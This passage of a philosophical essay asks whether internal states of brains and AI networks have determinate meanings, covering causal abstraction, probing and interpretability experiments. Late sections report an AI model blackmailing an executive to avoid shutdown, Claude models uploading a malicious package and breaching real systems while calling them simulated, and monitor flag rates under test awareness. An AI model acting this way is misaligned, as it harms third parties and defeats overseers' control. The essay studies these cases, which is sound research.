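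The man on the ladder is an easier case than the shopper. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about what moved them when the cause is noticeable and plausible, and a hat on a roof is both. But they would add that he and the neighbour are both right because anyone would have guessed it.

### Changing the words and the meaning separately

These experiments give good evidence that people's responses depend on how they interpret an event. But Lazarus's viewers, who saw the same film, heard different words, and the different sounds changed their brains in different ways. The clinician's announcement, the training in threatening endings, and the two introductions to Salinger's story also changed people's brains in different ways. Baumgartner's objection therefore applies to all of these experiments, so they cannot show that the content of an interpretation has effects apart from those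 of the brain state that carries it.

An experimenter can still find out whether a response follows the meaning of the words or their form. Suppose that the narrator of Lazarus's film says, "The boy is not in pain." We could replace this sentence in two ways:

| New sentence | Change in wording | Change in meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "None of this is hurting the lad" | Large | Very small |
| "The boy is now in pain" | One letter | Reversed |

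If viewers' stress depends on the meaning, the one-letter change should change their stress more than the complete rewording does. Testing this would turn Pylyshyn's point about the posters into an experiment. The experiment would need many such sentences, because any one might contain a word that people find upsetting.

Mathews and Mackintosh partly did this, since their training descriptions had little in common except that they ended well or badly, and the effect carried over to descriptions people had never seen. Yeshurun, Uri Hasson and Mai Nguyen came closer in another brain-scanning experiment. They changed a few words in each sentence of a story, such as "sobbing" to "laughing", to tell a different story with the same grammar. In another version they used near-synonyms, such as "crying" for "sobbing", so the story stayed the same.

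Changing the story had little effect on responses in the early auditory cortex but a large effect in regions that combine information over longer periods, including some that had distinguished the two interpretations of the Salinger story. Replacing words with synonyms did not have this effect. Other researchers have found that some of these regions also respond similarly when people hear the same story in different languages, or when some people read it and others listen.

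This is better evidence that responses follow meaning than any experiment that simply gives two groups different instructions. It may also encourage those who suspect that Pylyshyn's posters all put people into the same kind of brain state, because the scans seem to detect something that differently worded stories share once people have understood them. But a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, so two people's scans could match while their neurons were doing different things. And the researchers knew which scans should match only because they could read the stories and tell which ones meant the same thing.

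## Whether a system's workings settle what its internal states mean

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what scientists would still have to do if they could record everything in a brain and change any part of it. They could then trace every cause of the man's climb up the ladder, but they might not be able to show that one of his brain states means that his hat is on the roof, rather than anything else.

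### Rival translations

In *Word and Object*, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1960) raised this kind of problem about language. He imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit". To test the guess, she says "Gavagai?" in front of various things and notes whether people agree. They agree when there is a rabbit and disagree when there is an owl.

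Whenever people see a rabbit, they also see rabbit parts that are still attached to each other, so every observation that supports translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" supports "undetached rabbit part" equally well. The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether they are the same gavagai, but she would need a translation of the word for "same". Quine thought a rival translator could always translate that word as "belongs with" and keep his own reading of "gavagai".

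The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine concluded there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to, not just that the linguist can never discover it. He thought that a question has no answer if the physical facts do not settle it. For questions about meaning, he took the relevant facts to be how people are disposed to respond in different circumstances, and these fit both translations.

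Adding facts about the brain to Quine's evidence may not help much to settle whether "Gavagai" means rabbit or undetached rabbit parts, because any brain cells that fire when a rabbit is in view also fire when undetached rabbit parts are in view. History may not help much either. Quine imagines a kind of fly that lives near rabbits, so that people who see the fly beside a dim shape in the grass will agree when asked "Gavagai?". The fly might be part of what the word means to them, or just something they know about rabbits. Quine thought that even "historical clairvoyance", a view of every stage in how they came to know about the fly, would not show which.

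Davidson, who had been Quine's student, imagined an interpreter who must work out at the same time what a speaker means and what he believes. Suppose the man in the garden looks up at his hat and says "My hat is on the roof". He might mean what we would mean, or he might mean that his hat is in the cellar and be badly mistaken. The interpreter can make progress only by assuming that the man is mostly right and consistent. This assumption is called the *principle of charity*, though the philosopher Rawling points out that it is not charitable, since nobody can interpret anyone without it.

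Davidson agreed that more than one interpretation would always fit the evidence, but this worried him less. He compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. If he was right, there are facts about what the man believes, and we can report them in more than one way. The comparison is convincing where we can convert one interpretation into the other, but less so if one interpretation makes the man right about his hat and the other makes him wrong.

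### Whether a rock can run a program

We might do better by looking at the program the man's brain runs. A state might count as a belief about the hat because of the part it plays in that program. But we would have to know which program it is, and Putnam (in 1988) and the American philosopher John Searle (in 1992) argued that under loose rules for what counts as running a program, almost any object runs any program.

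Suppose a program goes through the states P, Q, P, Q. A rock warming in the sun goes through four slightly different states in four minutes, r1 to r4. If we define P as "r1 or r3" and Q as "r2 or r4", the rock has also gone through P, Q, P, Q. The same method works for a longer program, as long as the rock never returns to exactly the same state. Searle said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. If walls run WordStar, they presumably also run whatever program the brain runs, so running that program cannot be what gives brain states their meaning.

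The usual reply is that a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. If a typist had pressed a different key, WordStar would have shown a different letter, and the story about the rock does not cover such cases. The philosopher David Chalmers added that a program's state has several parts, and that each must correspond to a separate part of the object, with the object's parts causally related in the same way as the program's. Geiger and colleagues make this idea more exact.

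### Causal abstraction

Roughly, a simple model is a *causal abstraction* of a detailed system if interventions on the system have the same results, when translated into the model's terms, as the corresponding interventions on the model. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. In one version, a child sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does.

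A simple circuit can do this with four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. A1 and A2 stand for the shapes, and A3 and A4 for the faces.

- B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 match, and otherwise 0.
- B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 match, and otherwise 0.
- C, the answer, is 1 if B1 and B2 agree, and otherwise 0.

If the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs match, so B1 = 1, B2 = 1 and C = 1. If we then set B2 to 0 and leave everything else alone, B1 and B2 differ, so C = 0, which is the output the circuit normally gives when the faces are different.

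To test whether a neural network implements this circuit, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Match each variable in the circuit with a part of the network.
2. Give a rule for translating the states of each part into 0 or 1.
3. Run the network on 1, 1, 0, 1, where the faces differ, and record the state of the part matched with B2.
4. Run the network on 1, 1, 0, 0, but put the recorded state into that part.
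5. Check that the output translates as C = 0, as the circuit predicts.
6. Do the same for other inputs and other variables.

The general requirement is:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the circuit, and i is an intervention on the network. "Run" gives the values of all the variables after the intervention, τ translates the network's states into the circuit's, and ω translates the intervention into one on the circuit. We should get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and make it on the circuit.

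Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network that meets this requirement. One of its units outputs A3 − A4 and another outputs A4 − A3, but each outputs 0 when its difference is negative. The two outputs are equal only if the faces match, so "these outputs are equal" translates as B2 = 1.

A network that learns the task from examples is usually less tidy. In 2024, Geiger and other colleagues could not find B1 and B2 in any sets of neurons in such a network, but found them after *rotating* a layer, which means describing its activity by weighted sums of neurons instead of one neuron at a time. This is like giving directions by northeast and northwest instead of north and east.

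### A circuit that takes a shortcut

Rotating a layer seems harmless, but some redescriptions are much stranger. Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that does the same task in a different way:

- D1 is 1 if A1 and A2 match, and otherwise 0.
- D2 is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four inputs.
- C copies D2.

I will call this the shortcut circuit, and the one with B1 and B2 the step-by-step circuit.

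It gives the same answer as the step-by-step circuit for all sixteen possible inputs, but it never separately computes whether the faces match. Even so, we can translate it into the step-by-step circuit. We let B1 be D1, and say that B2 is 1 if D1 and D2 agree:

| Shapes | Faces | D1 | D2 (and C) | B2 after translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match | Match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Match | Differ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
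| Differ | Match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Differ | Differ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is 1 exactly when the faces match, as B2 should be.

We can translate interventions too, though less neatly. In the step-by-step circuit, we set B2 to 0 by fixing one value. To do the same in the shortcut circuit, we have to make D1 and D2 differ whatever the inputs are, so we replace the rule for D2 with "take the opposite value to D1". For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, D1 is still 1, so D2 and C become 0, as C did in the step-by-step circuit.

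It still seems wrong to say that the shortcut circuit checks whether the faces match. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions need not show where the detailed model represents each variable of the simple one. In the shortcut circuit, B2 would have to be represented in the relation between D1 and D2, but nothing in the circuit compares them.

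### When every network implements every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is very general. If we allow any translation at all, a network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, like all finite strings of text.
- Different inputs always put each layer of the network into different states.
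- For every possible output, each layer has some state that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match some of them with each step of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers interventions that use values the network or algorithm could reach by running on other inputs. Researchers normally make interventions of this kind.

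Roughly, the theorem works because each input puts every layer into a distinct state. A complicated enough translation can use that state to work out the input, and so the value each step of the algorithm should have. When someone intervenes on a step, the translation can select a layer state that makes the network produce whatever output the algorithm would give. Much of the computation between the input and the output is therefore done by the translation rather than the network.

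Sutter and colleagues also trained translations, some of which were neural networks, and measured how often interventions on a network gave the output that an algorithm predicted. With the most powerful translations, networks with random, untrained weights matched the step-by-step algorithm more than 80 per cent of the time on a version of the task with two pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing between two answers.

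They then tried language models. If a sentence says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm for this task has a variable that records the order in which the names appear. With a powerful translation, untrained language models matched this algorithm perfectly, even though they could not do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task.

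A translation trained on one set of names did badly when the researchers tested it on another. On the task with two pairs, no translation they trained did better than about 50 per cent for an algorithm that begins by copying the first input. Even if the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, researchers may not be able to find it.

### Ruling out translations

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion in a minimal sense. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if a translation exists, since someone who knew the translation could control the network by thinking in terms of the algorithm. But they deny that every such algorithm helps explain what the network does. To find the ones that do, we need some way to narrow down the translations.

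We could allow only simple translations, such as *linear* ones, which use weighted sums. This would exclude the translation of the shortcut circuit, because no weighted sum of D1 and D2 separates the cases where they agree from those where they disagree. The restriction also has some independent support, because a layer of a neural network typically begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activity, so it can easily use information in that form. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear translations came close to a perfect match only once the language model had learned the task.

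But allowing only linear translations might exclude too much. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol's position in the size of a pattern of activity and its identity in the pattern's direction, so no linear translation would find these variables.

It might also exclude too little. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model where one direction of activity varies with the gender of a sentence's subject, and an unrelated direction makes the model write "are" instead of "is". A linear translation can combine the two directions into one variable. If we copy this variable's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the activity changes along both directions, and the model switches to "are". The model then appears to follow the absurd rule that women take plural verbs.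 The researchers found such a variable in a real language model, using translations only slightly more flexible than rotations.

They also found a more plausible variable, for carrying the one in two-digit addition. Changing it made the model answer 81 instead of 91 to 27 + 64. But removing the activity that encoded this variable lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this does not prove that the model made no use of the variable, but it is good evidence that success under intervention is not enough to show that a model uses a variable.

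Geiger and colleagues put more weight on predicting new cases. Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces, and we think she works like the step-by-step circuit. If she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows, by making the same comparison on the new pair. If she fails, whatever corresponds to B2 in her brain does not represent sameness in general. Similarly, we learn little about the language model from a translation that works only for the names a researcher used to find it.

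This is a sensible demand, but we cannot always use prediction to choose between rivals. The two circuits give the same output for every input, so we would have to ask what they would do after some change. To make each report only whether the faces match, we could connect the output of the step-by-step circuit to B2, but we would have to add a new comparison to the shortcut circuit. Seeing more rabbits will not help Quine's linguist either, because the translations "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" predict the same responses.

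In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether we should expect a single correct way to divide up a network. Biologists describe a body in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain. Descriptions of organs and cells do not conflict, but someone who says that the shortcut circuit represents whether the faces match does seem to disagree with someone who says it doesn't.

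A theory of content could add a further restriction. If content depends on function, as Millikan, Neander and Shea think, a state represents a match only if something such as learning gave it that job. This would exclude the untrained networks, since nothing has given their states a job. But we would still need to know which states to apply the theory to. Geiger and colleagues point out that the algorithm we attribute to a system helps determine how we divide it into causally relevant parts, so we might have to know which algorithm the system runs before we could apply the theory that we hoped would tell us.

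### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes tests that people with different theories of content could use. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), she gives the example of a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To find out whether this is true, we need to know what it would be for the model to represent a word as a verb. Harding suggests that a pattern of activity represents a property if it meets three criteria:

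- *Information:* the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use:* the system uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation:* the pattern could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

To test for information, she suggests training a *probe*, a separate program, to predict the property from the activity. To test for use, a researcher would reduce the information, change as little else as possible, and see whether the system does worse.

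B2 in the step-by-step circuit meets all three criteria. It is 1 exactly when the faces match, so it carries the information. If a coin toss sets B2 instead, C is right only half the time, which shows that the circuit uses the information. If both faces are smiling but someone sets B2 to 0, B2 is wrong about the faces, and C is wrong as a result.

The shortcut circuit is harder to judge. If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, D2 alone carries no information about whether the faces match, but D1 and D2 together determine whether they do. To test whether the circuit uses this information, we could set D1 by a coin toss. Comparing D1 with D2 would then give no information about the faces, yet C would still always be right. This suggests that the circuit does not use the information.

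But flipping D1 alone corresponds to flipping B1 and B2 together, which would leave C unchanged in the step-by-step circuit too. Randomizing B2 corresponds to randomizing D2, which does ruin the answers. So the result of the test depends on what we count as changing only one thing. We can decide this for a circuit on a workbench by looking at the wires, but it is much harder for a network that spreads each variable over many neurons.

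Misrepresentation raises a different problem. Suppose a network nearly always behaves like the step-by-step circuit, but treats one pair of different faces as a match and so gives wrong answers. We would naturally say that it misrepresents those faces. But we could instead attribute to it an algorithm in which B2 is also supposed to be 1 for that pair. This algorithm fits the network perfectly and implies that the network represents everything correctly. An interpreter who took Davidson's principle of charity too far would choose it.

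We can say that the network has made a mistake only if we prefer the description that fits slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might prefer it because it is simpler and predicts new cases better, or because a larger system treats the network's answer as an error and corrects it. *Use and usability* (2026) gives a similar example from neuroscience: a brain area that responds both to faces and to objects that look like faces. If we assume that the area's task is to detect faces, because faces matter more to the animal, we can say that it misrepresents the objects.

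*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that we need not require misrepresentation, because it does not explain anything on its own. The paper also argues that Harding's criteria lose generality by depending on a particular task. Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers often want to explain why a model fails, as with "waltzes". Without the misrepresentation criterion, we could still say that a state helps a system do its task, but it would be harder to say that the state is true or false, as the man's belief about his hat is.

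Even when B2 meets all three criteria, it is about faces only because Geiger and colleagues stipulated that A3 and A4 stand for faces. What B2 represents could change while B2 kept working the same way, as with the depth mechanism in Egan's example.

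## Experiments on what the internal states of AI systems mean

Geiger and colleagues could stipulate what their circuit's inputs stood for, but nobody does this for the numbers inside a language model. The model turns each word of a text into a long list of numbers, its *activations*. Successive layers change the list, and the last layer gives a score to every possible next word. Researchers try to find out what a pattern in these numbers means by training a classifier to read it, by changing it and observing the output, or by getting a model to describe it in words.

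### The Othello network

In an early and influential experiment, *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "E3, D3, C4", until it could predict legal next moves. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. Othello discs change colour when the opponent traps them, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

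Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares. The network therefore met Harding's first criterion, information, but perhaps not the second, use.

To find out, the researchers altered the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the opposite colour, then let the network continue. Its predictions changed to match the altered board. It made about 0.1 errors per board in predicting which moves were now legal, compared with about 2.6 without this intervention. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network could not have memorised the right answers.

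Simple probes that used only weighted sums had got more than a fifth of the squares wrong. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found out why. The earlier probes had tested whether a disc was black or white, a distinction that suits people better than it suits the network. The network predicts moves for both players, and it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. When the researchers tested for "mine" and "yours" instead, simple probes worked very well.

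Larger models contain states that seem to stand for particular things. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a pattern that Anthropic's researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it, and responds most strongly only when the bridge is present in the input. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

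Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the pattern affects what the model says and is not just a by-product. That seems right, but such a large change puts the model in a condition it would never reach on its own. The answer also fits more than one meaning, since it could have come from a state that meant "the bridge is here" or from one that meant "talk about the bridge".

### Predicting when a model will be right

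A better test, which Geiger and colleagues favoured, is to predict new cases. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using five tasks and mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two others. In another, which Sutter and colleagues also used, it has to name which of two people received something.

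For the second task, earlier researchers had found activity that seems to record whether the recipient's name came first or second. Huang and colleagues used it to predict whether the model would be right about a new sentence:

1. Run the model on the new sentence and copy the activity that should record the position.
2. Put this activity into the model while it processes an old sentence that it normally gets right.
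3. Check whether the model now names the person in the copied position in the old sentence.
4. Repeat this with other old sentences. The more often it works, the more likely the model is to be right about the new one.

They call this *counterfactual simulation*. They compared it with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

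| Method | Prices in dollars (familiar) | Prices in lira (unfamiliar) | Names from another language (unfamiliar) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Probe on the last word of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The probe did best on familiar prices, but it did little better than guessing when the currency sign was changed. It had presumably learned to detect something that correlated with right answers in dollars but had little to do with how the model compared prices. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of ten kinds of unfamiliar input.

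This is good evidence that "first or second name" is more than a convenient label, because researchers can use it to predict what should happen when they move the activity to another sentence. But the method works best when researchers already know how the model does the task. On familiar multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where Huang and colleagues knew little about the mechanism, it predicted success slightly less well than the model's confidence did. They also found that some early activity strongly affected the output but did not help predict success, probably because the model computes it easily whether or not it gets the answer right.

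Harder reasoning is less well understood. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem would also solve altered versions of it. In the first trials, a probe was right 58 per cent of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

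### States a model can put into words

The researcher supplied the label in all these experiments. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, let the model's own vocabulary supply it. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in an activation would affect the words the model produces then or later, averaged over a thousand texts:

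J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Here h_ℓ(t) is the model's activation at layer ℓ and position t in a text, and h_final(t′) is its activation at the last layer at the same position or a later one. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ estimates what it will contribute to the last layer. The model's usual procedure for turning the last layer into words then gives a ranked list, such as "spider, web, insect". Because of the averaging, the list shows what the activation tends to make the model say across many contexts, not just what the model is about to say.

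The lens identifies states by their effects on words, so it is unsurprising that these states affect words. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". This confirms that the method works but provides little evidence about meaning, because a pattern that only pushed the model towards the word "rugby" would have had the same effect.

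A label is more interesting when it predicts an effect other than the model saying the word. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", though neither the sentence nor the answer contains that word. When they swapped the spider pattern for the ant pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the unspoken middle step made the expected new answer the most likely one 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in a smaller model, Haiku 4.5.

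To test whether the ant pattern simply contains a bit of "6", the researchers compared exchanging the middle step with exchanging the answer itself. Exchanging the middle step had its effect earlier, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model used that step to work out the answer.

They also tested whether one label predicts several effects. If a pattern means China, then substituting it for the pattern for France should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, each in the appropriate way, and it did. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the model's top answer was the expected one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the substitution. Countries worked best and number words worst. The labels therefore predict a good deal, but their predictions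 failed in nearly half the trials even at double strength.

Another experiment shows why researchers cannot assume that a model uses the information they read. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task was. They then exchanged the pattern for the one for French:

| Task | Effect of the exchange |
| --- | --- |
| Name the language | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
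| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | None: the model goes on in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | None: the model still notices an inserted French sentence |

The model must keep track of the language somehow to continue in it. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the study, describes the model as having at least two routes for using the same fact. The researchers might have concluded that the pattern had nothing to do with Spanish if they had tested only the last two tasks, or that it was the model's only record of the language if they had tested only the first two.

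### Descriptions in sentences

Single words cannot express much, so researchers have also tried to describe activations in whole sentences. A *natural language autoencoder* turns an activation into a short description, then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, the description preserved much of the information. The description may still contain false details that the rebuilding did not need, and Anthropic's researchers warn that the tool can make things up.

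Gurnee and colleagues told a model that they might have implanted a thought in it, then began its reply for it with a claim to have found one. With nothing implanted, the most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the question. When the researchers implanted the lightning pattern there instead, the model reported lightning, and in most trials it reported the implanted concept. Such reports can therefore depend on the state they seem to describe, even if the model would also have given a confident answer without an implanted thought. That readiness to answer looks like the behaviour of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who offered plausible reasons for choosing their stockings.

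In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found states in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions, and report that changing them alters the model's behaviour. Anthropic's summary for general readers, published under the same title (2026), suggests that such states may develop because training pushes models to act as a human-like character. The Luo Lab at Stanford concluded that a kind of psychiatric monitoring could be useful for language models.

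That might be true even if no model feels anything. A novelist needs some grasp of desperation to write about a desperate man, but she doesn't have to be desperate herself. If a pattern labelled "desperate" makes a model more likely to cheat, the label helps predict cheating, but the pattern might represent the desperation of a character the model is portraying.

### Taking a real system for a test

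Language models often behave differently when they take a situation to be a test. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the chance to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to shut it down. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that it was being tested. These figures alone do not show that taking the situation to be a test caused the difference, since something else might have affected both what the model wrote and what it did.

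Changing the internal states gives better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests. Removing those patterns could make the model behave maliciously when it had not done so before.

In 2026 several Claude models made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as part of an exercise. Anthropic had given them hacking exercises in which they had to find a secret on a target computer. It had told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password that leaked from one of them to get into a company's database. In the reasoning it wrote between actions, it kept calling its surroundings a simulation.

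Anthropic first took this reasoning largely at face value in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). It withdrew that reading in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

The researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1 per cent of its actions. So it could recognise such evidence, but something about the situation stopped it.

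The researchers also went back to points in the records, edited what the model had just read or written, and let it continue. They did the same with two other models, an unreleased research model that had broken into an outside system and Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.

| Model | Edit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger hints that the internet is real | It writes that the target may be real in 88 per cent of runs instead of 11, but goes outside the exercise just as often (about 45 per cent) |
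| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host is real and not a replica | It never uploads the package by the original route |
| Research model | Its reasoning begins with a statement that the situation is real | It backs off in every run, compared with 5.5 per cent without the edit |
| Research model | Its reasoning begins with a statement that the internet is simulated | It never backs off |
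| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company has existed for years | It acts against the company about as often as before (67 per cent instead of 69) |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access is not permitted | It acts against the company in 23 per cent of runs, mostly just by reading pages |

The results for Opus 4.7 fit what it had written. It had already written that the company was real, so further proof of this made little difference. It had also assumed that it had permission to attack, so evidence against that assumption made a large difference. The research model also behaved as we would expect from its stated view of its surroundings. But the edits to its reasoning inserted text that it had not written, and a model may continue a line of argument because the preceding text began it.

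Mythos 5 is harder to describe. If it uploaded the package because it was convinced that nothing was real, weakening that conviction should have made it more cautious. But stronger hints that the setting was real changed what it wrote and hardly affected what it did. It did stop when a line of text left no doubt that the internet was real, though in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Perhaps it would continue as long as it could still reason that the internet might be fake.

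Other results fit this suggestion. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of runs if it came just before the next action, but in only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether it might be doing real harm, it admitted that it might be in 27 per cent of answers if they described the question as private, and in 13 per cent otherwise.

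Davidson thought that an interpreter has to work out a person's beliefs and wants together, and Mythos 5 illustrates why. A model would upload the package if it cared about real harm but was sure that nothing was real, or if it had doubts but cared more about finishing its task. The upload fits both descriptions, but the edits count against the first.

Someone with a complete list of the model's activations could in principle predict its next word without calling anything a simulation, but they could not learn from the list which of the countless possible edits to try. The description "it took the internet to be a simulation" suggests changing the evidence about whether the internet is real. It also implies that certificates, company names and plain statements should all matter in the same way. This implication turned out to be partly wrong for Mythos 5, which is a reason to revise the description,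 but the error would be hard to state in terms of activations.

The researchers also used a natural language autoencoder to describe Mythos 5's internal states during 234 actions in which the model called its surroundings simulated. In 44 of these (19 per cent), the autoencoder described something, such as a payment page, as real. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence of unspoken doubt. But someone who considers whether a page is real and decides that it isn't must also represent its being real, so finding that thought in the model does not show whether the model accepted it.

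### What the labels can claim

David Chalmers raises this problem in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most current methods find concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers wants methods that find *propositional attitudes*, which combine a proposition, such as "the internet is simulated", with an attitude towards it, such as believing it, doubting it or wanting it to be true. As a long-term goal, he proposes *thought logging*, a system that would keep a running record of all an AI system's important attitudes. He allows that these may be only belief-like or desire-like states, so the project does not require first showing that AI systems have minds.

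A thought log of the PyPI incident would have been very useful. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads records of models' actions and flags dangerous ones, flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when the records included the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when they did not. But the edits to the record suggest that an accurate log might be hard to write. If what Mythos 5 says depends on who it thinks is listening, and hints that change its words do not change its actions, there may be no simple answer to whether it believed the internet was simulated. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

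Williams and colleagues point out that researchers cause confusion by using the word "feature" both for a pattern of activity and for what it stands for. "The model has a Golden Gate Bridge feature" can therefore be a claim about a vehicle or about its content, and the two claims need different evidence. To find the vehicle, researchers have to show where the information is and what changes when they alter it. To establish the content, they also need a theory of content that explains why the pattern stands for the bridge rather than for famous landmarks or the words people use about the bridge. The Othello researchers had to correct their account of the content even though they had already used the first probes to alter the network's representation of the board.

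Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that a model might use distinctions that no human concept fits. Researchers could then locate a state, measure when it occurs and predict the effects of changing it without being able to say what it means. Most methods would miss such states, because a probe needs examples that a person has already labelled.

Part of Pierucci and colleagues' argument is mathematical. There are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers. If a network's activity could vary continuously, there would be far more ways of dividing its possible states into two groups, so most of these divisions could have no description. This is correct, but it applies equally to the positions of a weathervane, and almost none of these divisions are ever used. Real networks also store their numbers to a limited precision, so every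 division has a description in principle, though it might be too long for anyone to read. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use distinctions that people cannot grasp.

The lens experiments offer some evidence, though it is hard to interpret. The patterns that Gurnee and colleagues could label with words accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. But much of the rest seemed to concern grammar and other bookkeeping, which linguists have concepts for even if the model has no single word for them. People can also learn new concepts. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and English speakers can learn to use them. "Mine" and "yours" were an unexpected way to describe an Othello board, but they were easy to understand once Nanda and his colleagues had suggested them. A xeno-representation, as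 Pierucci and colleagues call it, would have to be something people could not learn in this way, and they give no confirmed example.

Some philosophers think even familiar labels are only useful glosses. Egan, for example, holds this view of the contents scientists assign to brain states. A related worry is that fluent text makes people too ready to see a mind behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews this tendency and recommends descriptions that claim no more than a system has been shown to do. For Mythos 5, that might mean writing "it called the internet simulated, and stopped when told outright that it was real" instead of "it believed the internet was simulated".

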